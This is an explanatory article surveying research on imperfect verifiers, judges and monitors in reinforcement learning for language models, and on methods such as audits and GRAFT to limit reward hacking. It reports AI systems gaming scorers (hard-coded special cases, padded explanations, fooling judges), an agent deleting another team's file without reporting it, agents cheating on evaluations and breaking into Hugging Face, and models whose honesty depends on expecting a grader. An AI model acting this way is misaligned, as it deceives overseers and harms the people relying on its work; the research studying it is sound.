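Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a simple model of scorer noise. Let p be the false positive rate and n the false negative rate. With pass-or-fail scores, a right attempt earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. The gap between them, which gives the policy its direction, is

1 − p − n.

The tests for the refund function accepted 20% of the wrong patches (p = 0.2) and rejected 10% of the right ones (n = 0.1). A right patch scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. In a group with two of each, the mean score is 0.55, so the average advantages before any rescaling are +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect scorer. The policy still learns to favor right patches, but the signal is 70% as strong. If p and n add up to 1, the policy learns nothing from the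 score, and if they add up to more, it learns to favor wrong patches. The factor of 0.7 is exact only for versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation.

In the model, combining scorers can also weaken the learning signal even as it raises precision. In the earlier example with independent errors, requiring edits to pass both the tests and the judge raised precision from 82% to 92%. But right edits then pass only 72% of the time and wrong ones 6%, so the learning signal falls from 0.70 to 0.66. The stricter combination may still be better, because it leaves fewer wrong edits for training to reinforce.

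Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well training tolerates random errors in test results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided, with a fixed probability, whether to invert every test result for the whole group of attempts. They then measured the model's reward on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests.

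Training with clean tests raised the model's score from 0.487 to 0.890. At each error rate Plesner and colleagues tried up to 20%, the score stayed within one point of the clean result. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim to have found a safe threshold.

The noise model explains why this can work. Inverting a group's results turns advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1 into −1, +1, +1 and −1. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantages are 0.6 times the original ones, which matches the model's factor of 1 − p − n when the error rates p and n are both 0.2.

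At the same error rate, errors within a group lowered scores more. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of single attempts or single tests 10% of the time, the best scores were 3.0 to 4.6 points lower than with clean tests, though each figure comes from only one or two runs. They also replaced the tests with a judge that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with clean tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

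Results also differ between models in the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH500 when 40% of questions had inverted rewards, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, a level at which the noise model predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

In the experiments with inverted results, the errors did not depend on what the policy wrote, so it could not learn to get more errors in its favour. Real scorers often make errors on particular kinds of output. For example, a test may accept any patch that returns 90 for the jacket order, and a policy can learn to write such patches.

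Suppose that 40 of 100 patches are right and the tests reject 59 wrong ones. The last patch only adds a special case for the jacket order, and the tests wrongly accept it. The false positive rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and the learning signal is 0.98, so the noise model predicts almost perfect learning. However, the special case earns the same advantage as a correct repair, and it may be easier to write. If the policy eventually writes a special case whenever it can't find the general repair, the false positive rate rises to 100% and the signal falls to zero, even though the tests haven't changed.

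Gupta and Joshi call an error *exploitable* if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce doing so. They describe an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. One error made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. A policy trained with that checker answered 0.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for one trained with the unaltered checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a third trigger, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start of training.

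MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case from OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the model trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained further models on some of those answers, and several became fixated on creatures. A test of the reward model's overall accuracy could have revealed this preference only if it included such answers.

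Some accepted errors do less harm. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, tests that were too lenient inflated the training score by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. A checker's error rate can also change because the policy improves. One model-based checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi note that most published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so these rates may understate how often a policy will find an exploitable mistake during training.

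### Why the training record can't reveal these errors

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse mathematically how accepted errors spread. They model training as a smooth climb towards higher average reward, with a fixed pass-or-fail scorer that never rejects correct work. Let a be the share of attempts that the scorer accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Correct attempts then make up a(1 − q) of all attempts.

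If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted attempts rises from 10% to 30%, right attempts fall from 45% to 42%. The developer sees the reward improve by ten points. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

a × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of a).

At the starting point in this example, that happens if q grows by more than 1.8 points for every point that a grows.

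Two mechanisms determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted attempts, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become common. Second, training reinforces behavior that right and wrong attempts have in common, which can help one kind more than the other. For example, a policy that learns to study the expected values in the tests may write more general repairs, but it may become even better at writing special cases. Shared behavior can also help right attempts more, and if this effect is strong enough, the share of accepted errors shrinks.

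Afrin and Shihab showed that judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared mistake, and Moya and colleagues proved that the whole training record can't either. Suppose the tests accept both a patch that splits the coupon proportionally and one that splits it evenly. The tests return the same verdicts whichever rule the shop uses, so the training record is the same too. An algorithm that adjusts training based on this record can't guarantee fewer wrong patches without losing right ones, because an update that helps a shop with one rule would hurt a shop with the other.

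This result still applies when the tests are merged with a judge, if the merged verdict is the only evidence of correctness. The developer needs separate evidence about some of the accepted attempts, which Moya and colleagues call an *audit*. For example, a senior developer might check a sample of accepted patches by hand. If 5% of accepted patches are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong patch.

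Moya and colleagues then use the audit results to correct each update, so that accepted attempts that are wrong become less likely and right ones more likely. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the reward's tendency to reinforce errors. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline.

### A hybrid checker in mathematics training

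Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied a combination that worked well with one model and badly with another. They tested rule-based programs that check mathematics answers. These programs were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model re-examine every rejected answer, so an answer passed if either the program or the model accepted it.

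A model with 7 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 41.0% on six sets of mathematics problems before this training. Training with the program alone raised it to 55.0%, and training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3% but took 25.7% more time. On general science questions, where the program recognised only 47% of right answers, the hybrid's advantage was 3.6 points.

Huang and colleagues then trained the small language model to be a better checker. Among answers the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But the policy learned to exploit the checker. The training reward kept rising, while the policy's scores from GPT-4o, the reference judge, did not rise as much. The best version of the policy reached 55.6%, barely better than with the program alone.

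A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. Huang and colleagues found that checker models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with simple patterns, such as garbled text. Models that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a policy trained with one showed no reward hacking.

The hybrid gives credit for right answers that the program rejects, but it also rewards every wrong answer that the model accepts. HERO's reward model can never lift a failed answer above a passing one, so HERO is less exposed to the model's mistakes but does less to correct the program's. The hybrid makes more sense when the program rejects many right answers and the developer has tested the model against attempts to fool it.

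### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rising rubric score can be misleading because the judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because an answer may meet the criteria and still be worse overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures these two problems separately in models trained to answer medical and science questions.

The researchers trained one policy with GPT-4o mini as its judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades never affected the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

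With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge on 92.1%. This gap of about nine points between the judges led to a much larger difference in what the policies learned.

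The damage also appeared on a separate test, HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes throughout training. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. A developer could reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria, for example asking separately whether a refund deducts the coupon and whether orders without a coupon still work.

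The second problem persisted even with the strong judge. Models that marked answers with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged without it preferred the original one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly checked whether certain points were present, so they did little to penalise mistakes and padding.

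The panel's members may share mistakes, so the researchers treat it as a stronger reference, not the truth. They count a credit as wrong only when all three members reject it. If the panel is usually right, their figures for wrong credits are more likely to be too low than too high.

### An experiment with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task where a program can calculate the true score. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules use ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. The program works out exactly which features mattered to each decision, and the true score rewards an explanation for citing those and no others.

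The researchers made seven kinds of flawed scorer and measured each before training. Their main measure was *selection error*, the probability that a scorer ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether each scorer was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations above their true value on average. They then used each scorer to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

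| Scorer used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Confuses some closely related features | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Checks that the needed features appear, but ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

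The policies trained with the third and fourth scorers learned to pad their explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The fourth scorer gave a score of 0.940 at the end of training, although the true score had fallen to 0.667. A rubric for the refund function could fail in the same way if it rewarded a patch note for mentioning the real cause but did not penalise it for listing every possible cause.

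The scorer that checked only the decision was the worst at ranking explanations but did less damage. The policy almost always named the right decision, so every attempt in a group got full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Random mistakes in reading the explanations weakened learning, but errors that barely changed the ranking did no harm.

A language model used as a judge also did no harm here, unlike the weak judge in the rubric experiment. This judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula calculated the score. This narrow task may have left the policy less to exploit.

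Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that three things let developers predict the kind of damage before training: the selection error, whether the scorer is optimistic, and how often all scores reach the maximum in a short trial. This method adds to verifier fuzzing, which finds wrong answers that a check accepts but doesn't show how the check ranks other answers. Developers can't predict the amount of damage this way. The fourth scorer reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the reduction varied. The experiments cover only small models and one narrow kind of task.

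### How current agents behave

Outsiders rarely know which scorers a company used to train its largest models, but they can test how often the finished agents cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published such a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

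Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over the scenarios. The news site Albeu lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Albeu, Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself.

The wide range suggests that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents, but it doesn't show which training methods prevented cheating. An agent may also have a low rate partly because it can recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

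Cheating has been common in other tests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic wrote in September that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

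An agent may also behave well only because it expects a scorer to reward that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

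grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it.

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model follows the leadership instead.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while preferences between other authorities changed much less. In two further tests, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The results come from one training run and rely on beliefs the researchers implanted, so they don't show how strongly released models seek reward. But if a model behaves this way, adding a judge to the reward may teach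 it to be honest only when it expects a judge to check.

### Keeping some scores out of the reward

Some researchers therefore argue that developers should keep some scores out of the reward and use them to check whether the reward still measures the right thing. Training can't directly reward a policy for exploiting a scorer that doesn't affect its updates. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to those in a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail in that test, but did not improve the results of a broader assessment that the company had kept separate. The separate assessment showed that the improvement was less general than the blackmail test alone would have suggested.

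The separate scorer should also make different mistakes from the reward, but it need not use much compute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer compares the probability the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. If training is teaching the policy to meet the rubric, the difference should shrink. In four training runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. However, it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

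The case for separation is especially strong for a *monitor*, a scorer used to detect misbehaviour, because penalising a policy for what the monitor flags can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose GRAFT, which uses a monitor without changing any rewards. GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. One set is meant to hold useful skills and the other misbehaviour. Training updates both sets unless the monitor flags an attempt, in which case it updates only the second set, and twice as strongly. The developer removes the second set before using the model.

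Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the refund function. One is a general repair, one is a special case that the monitor flags, and two fail the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRAFT calculates the mean from the three unflagged attempts, which gives 1/3, and the standard deviation from all four, which gives 0.5. The advantages are +1.33 for both successful attempts and −0.67 for each failure. The special case keeps its high advantage, but it changes only the parameters that the developer will delete.

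The method also needs some training updates with the second set switched off, or the remaining model may work poorly. Ward and colleagues call these *anchor* updates and, in their main experiment, ran them on separate programming problems where cheating was impossible.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved number puzzles. The scoring allowed three kinds of cheating, and the monitor detected only one. Penalizing flagged attempts stopped the policy from using the detected kind, but it still cheated in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after they removed the second set of parameters. The share of puzzles it solved also rose by about 16 percentage points from before training, roughly as much as with the best alternatives. When they added and removed the same parameters but ignored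 the monitor, the policy still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

One explanation is that the policy already earns its reward from cheating that the monitor detects, so it has less to gain from finding other ways to cheat. The second set may also learn features common to several kinds of cheating. Ward and colleagues have little evidence on which explanation is right. GRAFT can fail if what the second set learns doesn't cover the cheating that the monitor misses.

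In another experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters learned from recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. The monitor labelled only a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, whereas the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without such instructions, most methods had low cheating rates, and GRAFT showed no clear advantage.

GRAFT can make the policy lose useful skills. If every attempt during training involves cheating, the policy gets no training on honest solutions, and some honest skills may end up in the set that the developer deletes. In smaller experiments without anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of six environments. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail, used simple programs as monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments, and limited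 those experiments to tasks with a single response. They did not test whether GRAFT works with a judge as the monitor or with an agent that learns through dozens of actions.

The main objection to keeping scores separate is that a score can't correct the policy if training doesn't use it. If a judge detects that a patch handles only the jacket order, but the reward still depends on the tests alone, training continues to reinforce the patch. In the rubric experiment, recording the weak judge's growing errors with the panel didn't reduce them, but using a better judge in the reward did. Moya and colleagues' analysis also supports this objection, since their audits improved the policy only because the results changed its updates.

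A developer can act on a separate score without adding it to the reward. If the score falls, the developer can stop training, return to an earlier version or repair the faulty scorer. In the rubric experiment, stopping near step 200 would have avoided the later decline. Choosing among versions favours those that happen to exploit the separate scorer, but choosing among 18 versions optimises for its score far less than hundreds of training updates on that score would. Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't train the policy to correct its mistakes.

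Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could combine the two uses, putting some monitors in the reward and using others to decide which parameters to update. Audits can be divided similarly. If senior developers have time to check 200 accepted patches, the results for 150 could be used to correct the training, and the other 50 could show whether the correction worked. Those 50 would give only a rough estimate. If five were wrong, the true share of wrong patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.
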